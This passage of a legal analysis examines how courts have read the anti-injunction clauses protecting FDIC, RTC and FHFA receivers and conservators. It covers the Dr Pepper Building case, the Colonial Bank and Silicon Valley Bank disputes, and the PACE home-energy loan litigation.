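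The remaining argument was that no agency has the power to sell a building illegally. The D.C. Circuit accepted that courts can enjoin a receiver that acts "beyond, or contrary to" its statutory and constitutional powers, but it refused to read into each of those powers a condition that the receiver obey every other federal law. Congress had put no such condition in section 1821(j), though it had put one in the federal labor relations statute, which protects certain management decisions only if they are "in accordance with applicable laws".

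*South Carolina v. Regan*, which exempted a state with no other remedy from the ban on tax injunctions, was harder for the majority to distinguish. The preservation groups were in much the same position, since FIRREA's claims procedure pays money and they had lost none. In a footnote, the majority attributed *Regan* largely to its tax setting. It also reasoned that courts grant injunctions when other remedies are inadequate, and preliminary injunctions to prevent irreparable harm. An exception for plaintiffs without an adequate alternative would therefore remove the bar in exactly the cases where a court might otherwise issue an injunction.

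The footnote does not distinguish between an inadequate remedy and no remedy. A bidder who loses an office building can usually claim money, even if money is a poor substitute, but the preservation groups could claim nothing. An exception for plaintiffs with no remedy would have left the clause in force against the many plaintiffs who could claim money.

The majority also observed that the building was no worse off than if the bank had never failed. It would have stayed in private hands, where the federal act does not apply, and Texas preservation law would still bind the buyer. Local law did delay DalMac, which had to show economic hardship to persuade the city to lift a demolition moratorium, the Lakewood Advocate reported. The building survived until 1997.

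### Wald's dissent and the rehearing

Judge Patricia Wald dissented, objecting that the court had taken little more than a week to decide a question that might immunize an agency "from court enforcement of the entire U.S. Code". She imagined a receiver that ran a hazardous waste facility in violation of the Clean Water Act and seriously damaged people's health. Under the majority's reasoning, no court could order the receiver to stop, because running the business was within its powers. She thought that if Congress had meant to grant such broad immunity, someone would have mentioned it while the bill was pending, and she compared the silence to Sherlock Holmes's dog that did not bark. The majority said it was deciding only the clear case in front of it, but Wald replied that its reasoning would cover almost any other case.

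In October 1993 the D.C. Circuit withdrew the decision and agreed to rehear the case, with Judge Laurence Silberman replacing Ginsburg, who had joined the Supreme Court. The National Trust's lawyer said in Historic Preservation League News' *US Appeals Court Rehears Dr Pepper Suit* (1994) that she expected a split decision and hoped the judges would find the FDIC's position too extreme.

The FDIC won unanimously in the D.C. Circuit's *Nat'l Trust for Historic Pres. v. Fed. Deposit Ins* (1994). The judges reinstated the earlier opinion except for its footnote on *Regan*, and Wald voted with them. Her concurrence, which Silberman joined, replaced the footnote. She did not think *Regan* applied only to taxes. She wrote that when a bar on lawsuits leads to a result this odd, a court should look for evidence that Congress meant something narrower. The Supreme Court had found such evidence in the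 tax statute's history in *Regan*, but neither she nor the lawyers had found any for section 1821(j). She doubted that Congress had contemplated a receiver selling crack cocaine from an unclaimed safe deposit box, but its words seemed to bar courts from acting "in virtually all circumstances". Randolph wrote separately to defend the old footnote.

The difference between Wald and Randolph did not change the result for the Dr Pepper Building, but it could under another statute. If the old footnote is right, a plaintiff gains nothing by showing that no other remedy exists. Under Wald's approach, the lack of a remedy would count whenever the history of an anti-injunction clause showed that Congress had assumed another remedy would be available.

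Wald was partly reassured that people injured by a receiver could generally sue for damages or file a claim, but she conceded that the preservation case seemed to be "the exception rather than the rule". She left open whether refusing an injunction might violate due process in some other case. The court also refused the groups a declaratory judgment, because a declaration has nearly the same practical effect as an injunction. So the D.C. Circuit never decided whether the FDIC had to obey the preservation act, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

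The decision on rehearing also conflicted with the Fifth Circuit's in *Sierra Club* (1993). In that case, as Farmer recounts, the FDIC had passed a failed institution's assets to another bank and promised to cover that bank's losses on any resale the FDIC approved in advance. It then approved the sale of a tract of Texas wetlands without the environmental study that another federal act requires. The Fifth Circuit let the suit for an injunction go ahead, reasoning that the FDIC was conducting ordinary corporate business and had no special need for speed. The Washington judges thought this would distort the FDIC's choices, because the agency can often choose whether to handle a failed bank's property as receiver or as insurer. If only a receiver had immunity, the FDIC would choose that role to avoid lawsuits, even when acting as insurer would bring in more money.

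### Exceeding a power and misusing one

Two other appeals courts drew the same line in disputes about money.

Jay and Nathaniel Gross had been senior officers of Bell Savings Bank in Pennsylvania for 20 years when regulators seized it in March 1991. They had nearly $500,000 in the bank's pension and profit-sharing plans. The RTC, which became the bank's conservator and four days later its receiver, refused to let them withdraw the money. It was investigating their part in the bank's failure and alleged that they owed the bank more than $1 million. The statute lets a receiver withhold part of an "insured deposit" from a depositor who may owe the bank money. Deposit insurance then covered up to $100,000. A district judge concluded that the RTC had no power to withhold anything above the insured amount and ordered it to place the funds in escrow with the court.

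The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, reversed. FIRREA gives the RTC power to withhold deposits and conserve a bank's assets. In *Gross v. Bell Savings Bank*, Roth (1992) held that a court may intervene only when the agency is "acting clearly outside its statutory powers". Withholding too much might entitle the Grosses to damages, but not to an injunction. Those damages could have been worth much less than the deposits. The new bank that had taken over Bell's accounts went into receivership soon after the district judge's order, and Roth acknowledged that uninsured depositors of a bank in liquidation are unlikely to be paid in full.

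In Houston, Terry Ward wanted to buy the Katy Plaza office building from a failed savings institution. The RTC rejected his offers in December 1990 and June 1991. It then included the building in a package of five properties for Patriot American Investors, at a total price of about $30 million. Ward calculated that the RTC was getting substantially less for Katy Plaza than the $3.8 million in cash he had offered. He also complained that it had demanded cash from him while letting Patriot buy on credit. The RTC's statute required it to maximize the return on its sales and to treat bidders fairly and consistently. Ward sued to stop the sale and, after it closed in August 1992, sought to undo it.

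The Fifth Circuit's *Ward v. Resolution Trust Corporation* (1993) rejected both requests. The judges distinguished doing something "clearly outside the statutory authority" of the RTC from "improperly or even unlawfully exercising" a power that it plainly has. Only the former could justify an injunction, and the judges did not decide whether it would, because the RTC plainly had the power to sell Katy Plaza. They reasoned that rescission was barred too, since taking the building back from the buyer would restrain the receiver as much as forbidding the sale. Ward could have claimed money through FIRREA's procedure, but he had not asked for any.

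A receiver has the power to sell real estate, so no court can stop a sale even if the receiver skips a preservation review, accepts too low a price or favors one bidder. Roth cited *Costa v. RTC*, a 1991 decision in which a Massachusetts federal court refused to enjoin a sale even if the RTC had acted fraudulently. The receiver would lose its protection only if it did something outside its powers, such as issuing its own binding ruling on a lawsuit against the failed bank, as FSLIC tried to do in *Coit*, or foreclosing on a building while the owner's bankruptcy automatically bars foreclosure. The rule is harder to apply when other people claim to own what the receiver holds, as happened after Colonial Bank failed.

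The outcome depends largely on how broadly a court describes the power. In *Gross*, the provision that let the RTC withhold deposits covered only insured ones, which suggests that the RTC could not withhold uninsured deposits. But the Third Circuit asked whether the RTC could withhold deposits in general, and concluded that it could. In *Ward*, the court similarly treated the RTC's duties to maximize returns and treat bidders fairly as instructions about how to sell, not limits on its power to sell. Both cases go further than the Dr Pepper decision because the RTC had allegedly broken rules that Congress wrote for the RTC itself, while the FDIC had allegedly broken a law about historic buildings.

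Describing powers this broadly lets a judge dismiss a case at the outset, though it leaves some plain violations in place. If every limit on a power were part of its definition, a judge would have to decide whether the receiver had complied with each limit before knowing whether the clause applied. That would require much of the litigation that the clause is supposed to prevent. In *Collins*, the Supreme Court later adopted, for section 4617(f), the distinction between exceeding a power and misusing it. A California federal court was still quoting Wald's 1994 version of the rule in July 2024.

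### The criticism and the proposed amendment

A fair criticism of the bar on injunctions is that it makes some federal statutes unenforceable against a receiver, namely those that protect the public and give no individual a claim for money. As Wald noted in her dissent, FIRREA provides no remedy for violations of preservation, environmental or worker-safety laws. The receiver may still have a duty to obey these laws in theory, but an outsider who wants compliance has to rely on persuasion.

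Two properties that Bloom studied show that persuasion works unevenly. In New York, preservationists sued the FDIC over Halcyon Hall, an 1893 hotel that later became a college. Their settlement in July 1993, two months after the first Dr Pepper ruling, called for listing the building on the National Register and gave them nine months to find a buyer who would accept preservation covenants. Bloom credits public pressure for the concessions. In Arizona, the RTC controlled a trailer park on the site of a prehistoric Hohokam village with known burials. Buried remains attract fewer supporters than a grand hotel. A state official found a buyer willing to pay for an excavation, but in August 1993 the RTC sold to the highest bidder with no protective covenants.

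Farmer thought the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 1821(j) was the more reasonable one, and that Congress should therefore amend the section. His amendment would keep the bar but let a court enjoin a receiver that was breaking a federal law, or was about to, if the person harmed had no other way to get relief. The FDIC could still avoid an injunction if it overcame a strong presumption against the agency and showed that compliance would defeat FIRREA's purpose.

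Farmer also argued that the existing clause violates due process when it leaves a plaintiff with no remedy. He relied on *Bob Jones University v. Simon* (1974), in which the Supreme Court would not let a university enjoin the government from revoking its tax exemption. The justices stressed that the university could pay the tax and sue for a refund, and said their conclusion might differ for someone with no access to a court. The preservation groups were in that position, but due process protects a person's own life, liberty and property, and it is not obvious that an interest in saving somebody else's building qualifies.

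The amendment would change fewer outcomes than its critics might fear. Ward and the Grosses had money claims, so courts would still have refused them injunctions. A court would have decided the National Trust's preservation claim, and if the Trust had won, the FDIC would have had to consult before selling.

The main objection, which Farmer acknowledged, is delay. Receivers would face many more lawsuits while they liquidated assets, court dockets would fill up, and in another savings and loan crisis the delay could be very expensive. The Dr Pepper sale is not a good example of this danger, because First Republic had failed more than a year earlier and a review of a month or two would have added holding costs without endangering any depositor. But a receiver sometimes has only a weekend to sell an entire bank, and then even a short review could ruin the sale. Farmer's answer was to let judges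 decide case by case how urgent a sale is, but that requires a hearing, which the receiver may not have time for.

The other reply relies on the statute's text. Congress wrote "no court may take any action" and attached no condition about other laws, though it has attached one elsewhere. In *Rosa v. RTC* (1991), the Third Circuit refused to stop the RTC from ending a pension plan, allegedly in violation of federal pension law, but expressly left open what would happen if a plaintiff had no other remedy. The D.C. Circuit later decided that question. Wald, who had resisted the answer longest, wrote that Congress could change it, but Congress has not adopted Farmer's amendment.

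## Colonial Bank: a receiver holding property that others claim

Nobody disputed that the FDIC owned the Dr Pepper Building when it arranged the sale. But a failed bank usually also holds other people's property, such as the contents of safe deposit boxes or mortgage papers left for safekeeping. When Colonial Bank collapsed in August 2009, Bank of America claimed that more than $1 billion of the loans and cash held there had never belonged to Colonial. A federal judge in Florida concluded that section 1821(j) did not protect the FDIC's control of such property, and issued an injunction. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, overturned the injunction in *Bank of America National Association v. Colonial Bank* (2010).

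### An injunction that lasted 230 days

The loans came from Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, a mortgage lender. Ocala Funding bought them with money from a group of secured lenders. Bank of America represented those lenders and held the loan papers as collateral for them. Between June and August 2009, Bank of America sent thousands of the loans to Colonial, under letters stating that Colonial would hold them in trust and help sell them to Freddie Mac. Colonial had 15 days after receiving a loan to turn over the sale price or return the loan. Freddie Mac bought more than 6,000 of the loans and paid Colonial over $1 billion.

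In early August, as word spread that Colonial was failing, Bank of America asked for everything back. Colonial refused twice, and the dispute went to court:

- August 12, 2009: Bank of America sued Colonial.
- August 13: Without hearing from Colonial, the judge issued a temporary restraining order that barred it from selling, pledging or transferring the loans or the money.
- August 14: Alabama regulators appointed the FDIC as Colonial's receiver, and the FDIC soon replaced Colonial as the defendant.
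- August 21: The FDIC filed an emergency motion to dissolve the order, citing section 1821(j).
- September 8: The judge rejected the FDIC's argument and converted the restraining order into a preliminary injunction. The FDIC appealed the next day.
- October 19: At the FDIC's request, the judge paused the lawsuit so that Bank of America could go through FIRREA's claims process, but left the injunction in force.
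- November 19: Bank of America submitted its claim to the FDIC.
- April 26, 2010: The Eleventh Circuit vacated the injunction and told the judge to dismiss Bank of America's request for it, because the court had no jurisdiction.

The clause did not forbid the original restraining order, because Colonial was still a private bank on August 13. The clause applied from the next day, when the FDIC became receiver. The restraining order bound the receiver for 25 days, and the injunction that followed stood for 230 days although the court had no power to issue it.

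While the injunction was in force, the FDIC could store the loans but could not sell them or give them back. In the Eleventh Circuit's view, it could not even process claims to them. FIRREA gives a receiver 180 days to decide a claim, so the injunction lasted longer than the procedure it interrupted. If a trial judge misreads an anti-injunction clause, the receiver can lose most of a year before an appeals court corrects the mistake, even if the appeal is expedited, as it was here.

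### Why ownership did not matter

Bank of America saw itself as a customer who wants the contents of a safe deposit box, not as one of Colonial's creditors. It argued that property that never belonged to the failed bank never became part of the receivership, and that a receiver that disposed of it would therefore be exceeding its powers.

Judge Anderson rejected this argument for a panel that included Sandra Day O'Connor, the retired justice who had written *Coit*. FIRREA lets a receiver transfer "any asset or liability of the institution" without anyone's consent. The same provision expressly includes assets "associated with any trust business", and a bank's trust business consists of holding property for others, so the words "of the institution" do not exclude all property that belongs to others. The receiver may also pay the failed bank's valid obligations and decide claims against it.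 Someone has to collect whatever a closed bank has on hand, work out who owns it and deliver it to the right people, and Anderson pointed out that only the receiver could.

Deciding who owned the loans was therefore part of the FDIC's job, and an injunction based on Bank of America's ownership would have stopped the FDIC from making that decision. Bank of America feared that the FDIC would decide wrongly, but Anderson reasoned that the FDIC would then be misusing its power rather than exceeding it, and that a court could correct the error later. He concluded that the clause barred the injunction even assuming that Colonial had never held title to the loans.

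Two trial courts had given Bank of America some support. A Massachusetts court had been willing to decide whether a cash machine was part of the building a failed bank leased, in which case the FDIC could not remove it. A Georgia court had held that it could stop the FDIC from foreclosing on property if the failed bank's lien had ended before the takeover. Anderson did not find these decisions persuasive. Neither case involved cash or loan papers in the failed bank's own accounts, and neither court had considered whether its order would restrain a proper function of the receiver.

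The Eleventh Circuit left open what would happen if a receiver refused to return clearly stolen property, or property that it admitted belonged to the claimant. Bank of America argued that the FDIC had made such an admission, but the court found none in the record. The court probably left the issue open because, in either situation, the receiver would have no real question of ownership to decide.

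*Telematics*, the 1992 dispute over a pledged certificate of deposit, also involved property that the receiver might have had no right to. But the First Circuit pointed out that Telematics never argued that the FDIC was exceeding its powers by trying to collect. Under both decisions, a receiver with a disputed claim to property can act on the claim first and defend it in court afterward.

### The claims process

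Bank of America could still pursue the loans through FIRREA's claims process, and it had to complete that process before a court would decide who owned them. The receiver has 180 days to decide a claim and can extend that deadline only if the claimant agrees in writing. A claimant who then sues within the 60 days allowed gets a fresh hearing, in which the judge does not defer to the receiver.

Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company went through every step of the claims process. It had about $2.1 billion on deposit when California regulators closed the bank on March 10, 2023. The government announced that all depositors would get their money, and the parent withdrew $180 million before the FDIC blocked its accounts on March 16. The parent filed claims for about $1.93 billion on July 10, 2023. The FDIC rejected them 179 days later, on January 5, 2024, and the parent sued 60 days after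 that, on March 5. The last three dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *SVB Financial Group v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2024).

Judge Beth Labson Freeman rejected the FDIC's argument that the parent had given up several of its legal theories by leaving them out of its claim forms. She reasoned that a claim has to give the receiver adequate notice, and that the parent had done that by setting out the facts.

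The court stage took much longer than the administrative one. Freeman ruled on August 28, 2026, after a 12-day trial and more than three years after the parent had filed its claims. *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (Stempel, 2026) reports that she held the trust that had taken over the parent's claims responsible for risky investment decisions by the parent's former executives. According to ArentFox Schiff, which represented the FDIC, that liability exceeded the $1.71 billion then in dispute and canceled it out. The parent's side got a full trial before an independent judge, but the FDIC was also able to deduct what the parent owed the failed bank. Law360's *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff* reports that the federal appeals court in New York has separately held that the FDIC could keep that defense without filing a claim in the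 parent's bankruptcy.

Claimants can also lose by suing in the wrong court. FIRREA allows the lawsuit only in the federal district court where the failed bank had its principal place of business or in the one in Washington, D.C. In *Panos v. Fed. Deposit Ins. Corp*, the executors of an estate sued over Signature Bank in a New York state court. The FDIC moved the case to a federal court in New York that could have heard it if the executors had started there. The Second Circuit still upheld the dismissal in October 2025, in an order that does not bind later courts. Because the state court never had jurisdiction, the federal court acquired none when it received the case.

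Not every request for review preserves the right to sue. After a rejection, a claimant may ask for further review within the agency instead of going to court. In *Hanson v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, the Eighth Circuit held that a debt collection defendant's request for such a review did not entitle him to press counterclaims in court.

The claims process covers only claims against the failed bank or its receiver. A Swedish public pension agency sued Signature's former officers and its auditor, KPMG, for misleading investors about the bank's condition. The FDIC argued that the agency had to file with the receiver first because the claims related to the bank's actions. The Second Circuit rejected that argument in *Sjunde AP-Fonden v. FDIC* on August 19, 2026, because the agency sought nothing from the bank or the FDIC. These two Signature rulings interpret the claims process and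 do not change section 1821(j).

### What a claimant gets after a sale

By the time a court rules, the receiver may have sold the property. Under *Ward*, the office-building case, a court cannot undo a sale that the receiver had power to make, so the claimant has to accept money.

A receiver often pays with a receiver's certificate instead of cash. The certificate entitles its holder to a proportional share of the proceeds from the failed bank's assets, in the order of priority set by statute. If the assets cover 40 percent of the claims in a given class, a certificate for $1 million is worth $400,000. The claimants in *Battista v. FDIC* demanded cash from the FDIC's own funds, but two lower courts refused, according to the Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court. FIRREA also limits each claimant to what it would have received in an ordinary liquidation. In the Ninth Circuit, which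 covers California and other western states, claimants also get no interest for the years before judgment, and Freeman struck the parent's request for it in the Silicon Valley Bank case.

Bank of America raised this problem at oral argument, where it worried that it would not be paid in full. The Eleventh Circuit answered that Bank of America could claim priority over other creditors and ask for an expedited decision under FIRREA. The priority matters more than the speed, because without it an owner whose property has turned into cash in the receiver's account would have to share that cash with the failed bank's general creditors.

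A claimant may also be able to sue the buyer. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in Opposition*, the Ninth Circuit has held that FIRREA's limits on lawsuits do not protect people who acquired assets from a receivership that has since ended. This offers some help to an owner who can trace the property, but only after the receivership ends.

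### Broken contracts: *Volges* and *Sharpe*

Other claimants seek property because the receiver, or the bank before it failed, agreed to hand it over. The appeals courts have treated these claimants inconsistently.

Attila Volges had borrowed $1.6 million from a savings institution against six properties and had paid nothing since 1988. After the lender failed, the RTC agreed to let him pay off the mortgages at a large discount if he paid by November 29, 1993. He missed the date, and the RTC scheduled an auction of the mortgages. Volges sued, saying that the two sides had changed the deadline orally.

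In *Volges v. Resolution Trust Corporation* (1994), the Second Circuit vacated an order that told the RTC to keep certain mortgages while a magistrate looked into the facts. The trial judge had reasoned that a receiver can cancel contracts the failed bank made, but that nothing in FIRREA lets it break its own. The appeals court held that selling a failed institution's mortgages is one of a receiver's main functions, and that a promise to sell them to someone else does not take the sale outside its powers. If everyone with an unfinished contract could get an injunction, the judges wrote, the clause barring injunctions would be "severely restricted, if not meaningless". Volges could still file a claim for damages.

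Whitney and Mona Sharpe did better in California. They and Pioneer Bank had lent money to the same real estate partnership, and all three parties ended up in a lawsuit. To settle it, Pioneer agreed to wire the Sharpes $510,000 by noon on July 8, 1994, in exchange for the partnership's promissory note and a document releasing their lien. The Sharpes delivered both documents. Pioneer gave them two cashier's checks instead of wiring the money, and state regulators seized the bank after it closed for the day. The FDIC refused to honor the checks. The Sharpes sued on August 1, and two weeks later the FDIC put the lien release on the public record.

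The FDIC treated the Sharpes as ordinary creditors. It gave them $100,000 in cash and a receiver's certificate for $380,000, half of which it later paid. In total they received $290,000 of the $510,000, and they no longer had a lien.

In *Sharpe v. FDIC* (1997), the Ninth Circuit held that section 1821(j) did not bar the Sharpes from seeking a declaratory judgment or rescission, which would undo the settlement. Under FIRREA, a receiver can get out of a burdensome contract only by repudiating it within a reasonable time and paying compensatory damages. The FDIC had instead kept what the Sharpes gave up without paying the full price, and the court did not regard recording the release on those terms as a function that FIRREA authorized. The court also held that the Sharpes had never needed to go through the claims process. Otherwise, it reasoned, the FDIC could break any contract that a failed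 bank had made, keep the benefit and make the other party file a claim alongside the bank's creditors.

This is hard to reconcile with *Volges*, which the Ninth Circuit cited with approval. The Second Circuit had asked whether FIRREA authorized the sale, while the Ninth Circuit asked whether it authorized the breach. A statute is unlikely to expressly authorize a breach of contract or any other wrong, so if the Ninth Circuit's question were always the right one, every unlawful act would exceed a receiver's powers. In Florida, the trial judge in the Colonial case had used nearly the same words as *Sharpe* about a receiver that "asserts authority beyond that granted to it", and the Eleventh Circuit reversed.

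*Sharpe* is easier to defend on a narrower ground. Congress had set a procedure for escaping a failed bank's contracts, and the FDIC bypassed it. In *Volges*, the receiver had made the contract itself, and the trial judge thought the repudiation power did not cover such a contract, so the RTC had not bypassed the procedure. The result is still odd, because it leaves a receiver freer to break its own promises than those of the bank it took over. The Sharpes' victory may have come too late to restore the lien. The judges did not know who held title to the property by 1997, and they sent the case back for the trial court to decide what remedy was still possible.

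Damages for breach are less controversial, though not entirely settled. In *Bank of Manhattan, N.A. v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corp.* (2015), the Ninth Circuit majority held the FDIC liable for breaking a contract that a failed bank had made before the receivership. The dissenting judge argued that a receiver owes nothing for a transfer that FIRREA lets it make without consent. The judge added that even a party whose contract the FDIC has repudiated cannot recover lost profits, and thought the loss of a right of first refusal fell in the same category.

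### Declaratory judgments and orders to perform a contract

Most courts decide whether section 1821(j) bars another form of equitable relief by asking how the order would affect the receiver. They usually find that it bars orders to perform a contract. An order requiring the RTC to sell the mortgages to Volges, for example, would have prevented it from auctioning them, just as the injunction that the Second Circuit vacated had done. An award of damages for the same breach would not have stopped the auction.

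Whether a declaratory judgment restrains a receiver depends on what it declares. If a court declares that a failed bank owed a customer $2 million, the receiver still controls the assets and decides how to raise the money, much as in *Coit*. But a government agency can hardly go ahead with a planned sale after a court declares that it would be illegal, which is the declaration the preservation groups wanted in the Dr Pepper case.

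In the Silicon Valley Bank case, the FDIC asked Freeman to dismiss the parent's request for a declaration about its deposits. She refused in November 2024, reasoning that the clause limits injunctions and does not prevent a court from stating what a receiver and a creditor owe each other. She distinguished a 1999 Texas decision in which the plaintiff sought a declaration "akin to" an injunction. Her conclusion fits the older cases on these facts, because the parent mainly wanted a ruling on who was entitled to a sum of money.

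Another part of the same order is more doubtful. The parent had also asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to make the FDIC turn over the deposits under bankruptcy law. Freeman let that claim proceed because the clause does not protect a receiver that exceeds its powers, and the complaint accused the FDIC of acting lawlessly. Although a judge must accept a complaint's factual allegations at that stage, almost everyone who sues a receiver accuses it of breaking the law, and in the Eleventh Circuit's view the clause applies even when the accusation is true. If an allegation of lawlessness were enough, a receiver could seldom use section 1821(j) to end a case early.

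The Fifth Circuit has recently read a neighboring provision, section 1818(i), much more strictly. That section bars courts from affecting certain FDIC enforcement orders "by injunction or otherwise". In August 2025 the court held that these words keep district courts from hearing even constitutional challenges to the FDIC's in-house enforcement proceedings, and in March 2026 it declined to reconsider, according to the law firm Orrick's *Fifth Circuit denies petition to review district court jurisdiction over FDIC enforcement* (2026). The phrase "or otherwise" leaves little room for declaratory judgments. Section 1821(j) lacks that phrase, but its ban on "any action" that would "restrain or affect" a receiver is about as broad. A court that followed the Fifth Circuit's approach could therefore refuse declarations that Freeman would allow.

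## The home-energy loan cases: acting as conservator or as regulator

Bank of America and the other claimants in the FDIC cases argued that a receiver had exceeded its powers. The local governments and environmental groups that sued the FHFA in 2010 argued instead that the agency had not been acting as a conservator. The FHFA also regulates the companies it runs, and section 4617(f) does not protect it in that role.

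As regulator, the FHFA must see that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the federal home loan banks operate safely and in the public interest. Before it adopts a regulation, it must publish a proposal and consider the public's responses, a procedure called notice and comment. People harmed by a regulation can usually challenge it in court. As conservator, the FHFA makes business decisions for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and does not have to seek public comment first.

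### Loans that came ahead of the mortgage

The dispute was about Property Assessed Clean Energy (PACE) programs, in which a city or county pays for a homeowner's solar panels, insulation or efficient windows, often with money from selling bonds. The homeowner repays the cost over a number of years through a charge added to the property tax bill. In most states with such programs, the debt created a lien, or claim on the house, that ranked ahead of the mortgage, even one taken out years earlier. If the owner defaulted and the house went to a foreclosure sale, the mortgage holder bore two losses. The overdue installments came out of the proceeds first, and the rest of the debt stayed with the house, so a buyer would probably offer less for it.

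California authorized home-energy loan programs in July 2008. By June 2012 more than 25 states had passed similar laws, according to the FHFA's *Enterprise Underwriting Standards* (2012), a proposed rule that came out of the litigation. The White House promoted the programs, and in February 2010 California's energy commission awarded $30 million in federal money to five municipal programs.

The FHFA objected to the lien's priority. It complained that many programs lent against a home's value without checking whether the owner could repay, and that states had considered loans of 10 to 40 percent of a home's assessed value. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, answered that the debts were relatively small, that lower energy bills made owners less likely to default, and that the improvements raised the home's value. It also argued that the programs needed the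 priority to succeed. *People of the State of California v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2012), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that Barclays Capital had similarly told the programs' supporters that it expected bonds without the priority to rate below investment grade and investors to demand high interest. Still, at least four states, including Vermont and Maine, had ranked the energy debt behind the mortgage.

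### The directive of July 2010

On July 6, 2010, the FHFA announced that PACE programs with first liens raised "significant safety and soundness concerns". It called for a pause in the programs and directed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to protect themselves, for example by tightening their limits on borrowers' debt in places that offered the loans. It also told the home loan banks to review their collateral policies. The agency exempted homeowners who already had PACE loans and programs whose liens ranked behind the mortgage.

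The FHFA cited no statute for its decision and did not say whether it was acting as conservator or regulator. Eight days later its acting director defended the decision in a regulator's terms, referring to "our safety and soundness obligations" (DeMarco, 2010, *Statement of FHFA Acting Director, Edward J. DeMarco, on PACE Programs*).

The outright ban followed on August 31, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders they would no longer buy mortgages on houses with new first-lien PACE debts. An owner who wanted to refinance generally had to pay off the whole energy debt first. The two companies owned or guaranteed close to half of the country's home loans, so lenders tended to follow their requirements. Even before the ban, Inside Climate News' *Villains Again?* reported that more than 20 cities and counties were having to rethink PACE programs for which they had $150 million in federal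 grants.

On February 28, 2011, while the lawsuits were under way, the FHFA's general counsel wrote to the two companies' lawyers. This time the agency called itself "the Conservator", invoked section 4617 and directed the companies to keep refusing the mortgages. In a June 2012 news release, the FHFA (2012) said it had ordered the ban "as conservator".

### The California orders

Judge Claudia Wilken heard the suits by California, two of its counties, the city of Palm Desert and the Sierra Club. In August 2011, she held in *City of Palm Desert v. Federal Housing Finance Agency et al* (Wilken, 2011) that section 4617(f) did not apply. She found that the powers the statute gives a conservator do not include making rules for whole classes of mortgages, which she considered a regulator's work.

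Sonoma County had asked her to set aside the FHFA's policy, but her preliminary injunction left it in force and required only that the agency put it through notice and comment. The FHFA had not identified any harm that this would cause. It complied while it appealed. In January 2012 it asked for comments and received 33,000, and in June it proposed a rule that would keep the policy, along with some alternatives. It also announced that it would withdraw the proposal if it won the appeal. The Ninth Circuit had meanwhile suspended the part of the injunction that required a final rule.

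In August 2012 Wilken ruled for the plaintiffs again, this time after considering the evidence. Because courts are presumed to have the power to review agency actions, she required the FHFA to prove that it had acted as conservator, and she found that it had not. The ban covered every future purchase of a class of mortgages, and the July 2010 directive had also gone to the home loan banks, which were not in conservatorship. She dismissed the February 2011 letter as a "post-hoc effort" to recharacterize the agency's actions.

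Wilken's best evidence was a similar problem that the FHFA had handled differently. Some deeds require a payment to a third party each time the property changes hands, often for 99 years. In August 2010, six weeks after the PACE directive, the FHFA asked for public comment on guidance against buying mortgages on such properties. After several thousand responses, it switched to a formal regulation that was narrower than the proposed guidance. The final version, in March 2012, exempted fees that go to homeowners' associations and directly benefit the property. Wilken thought the FHFA could not arbitrarily act as regulator in one case and as conservator in such a similar one. The episode also suggests that an earlier chance to comment might have helped supporters of PACE.

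She ordered the FHFA to finish the process and publish a final rule. The judgment gave it 210 days from October 16, 2012.

### Three appeals and three tests

The Second Circuit ruled first, eight days after that judgment, on appeals by the NRDC and the town of Babylon. In *Town of Babylon v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, Judge Winter (2012) reasoned that no court could review the FHFA's order if it was directed to an institution in conservatorship and was within a conservator's powers. He thought that protecting a company from a financial risk was squarely within those powers, and that the bar on review would mean little if it did not cover such an order. The FHFA had not said in which role it was acting, but he considered this irrelevant because the clause requires no "talismanic incantation". He therefore did not need to decide how much weight the February 2011 letter deserved.

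Under this test, a court could in principle review one part of the directive and not another. Section 4617(f) did not shield the instruction to the home loan banks from review. But the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge that instruction, because the FHFA had told the banks only to review their policies, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the banks would behave differently if a court struck it down.

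A similar problem defeated the plaintiffs' claim against the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks and had warned those banks about PACE liens on the same day. Even without that warning, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have refused the mortgages, so the plaintiffs could not show that banks would return to their old lending practices. The FHFA's immunity therefore helped end the claim against the OCC, although section 4617(f) does not protect the OCC.

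The Eleventh Circuit looked more closely at the directive in *Leon County v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, decided on November 9, 2012. Barkett (2012) acknowledged that an order covering an entire category of mortgages "contains an aspect of rulemaking", and said a court should therefore make sure that the FHFA is not evading its duty to consult the public. She considered the directive's subject matter, purpose and outcome, and whether public comment might be useful or intended by Congress. She thought the directive looked like a management decision because it concerned one kind of lien on a relatively small number of mortgages. General criteria for all of the companies' mortgage dealings would have had "the mark of a regulation".

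Barkett also thought that public comment mattered less here because critics were only disagreeing with a business judgment about risk. That understates the disagreement, since PACE supporters wanted the FHFA to weigh energy savings and jobs against the risk to the two companies, and Wilken had seen no evidence that it did. A regulator has to consider the public interest, while a conservator trying to preserve a company's assets can leave such benefits out. The agency's choice of role therefore affected what it had to consider as well as who could review it.

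On March 19, 2013, a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel reversed Wilken. In *County of Sonoma v. FHFA*, Murguia (2013) asked whether the ban was a lawful exercise of the FHFA's authority as conservator. She reasoned that deciding which mortgages are too risky to buy is part of carrying on the two companies' business and preserving their assets. The FHFA had left alone the programs whose liens ranked behind the mortgage, which she took as further evidence that it was concerned about the companies' assets.

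She also answered two of Wilken's main points. The FHFA had given the home loan banks a different instruction from the one it gave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which suggested to her that it was not regulating all of them together. Regulations are typically broad and apply to future cases, but the same is true of many business decisions, so those features could not show whether the agency was acting as conservator or regulator.

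Murguia did not discuss the rule on transfer fees. One possible answer is that the final version imposed a prohibition on the home loan banks, which the FHFA could do only as regulator.

Because the FHFA had acted as conservator, the district court had no jurisdiction, even though Wilken had ordered only a procedure and left the ban in place. Murguia vacated the order about eight weeks before the final rule was due, without deciding whether the Administrative Procedure Act required notice and comment. None of the nine judges who heard the three appeals dissented. That July, the FHFA withdrew the proposed rule in *Enterprise Underwriting Standards* (2013) and announced that it had no plans to change its policy.

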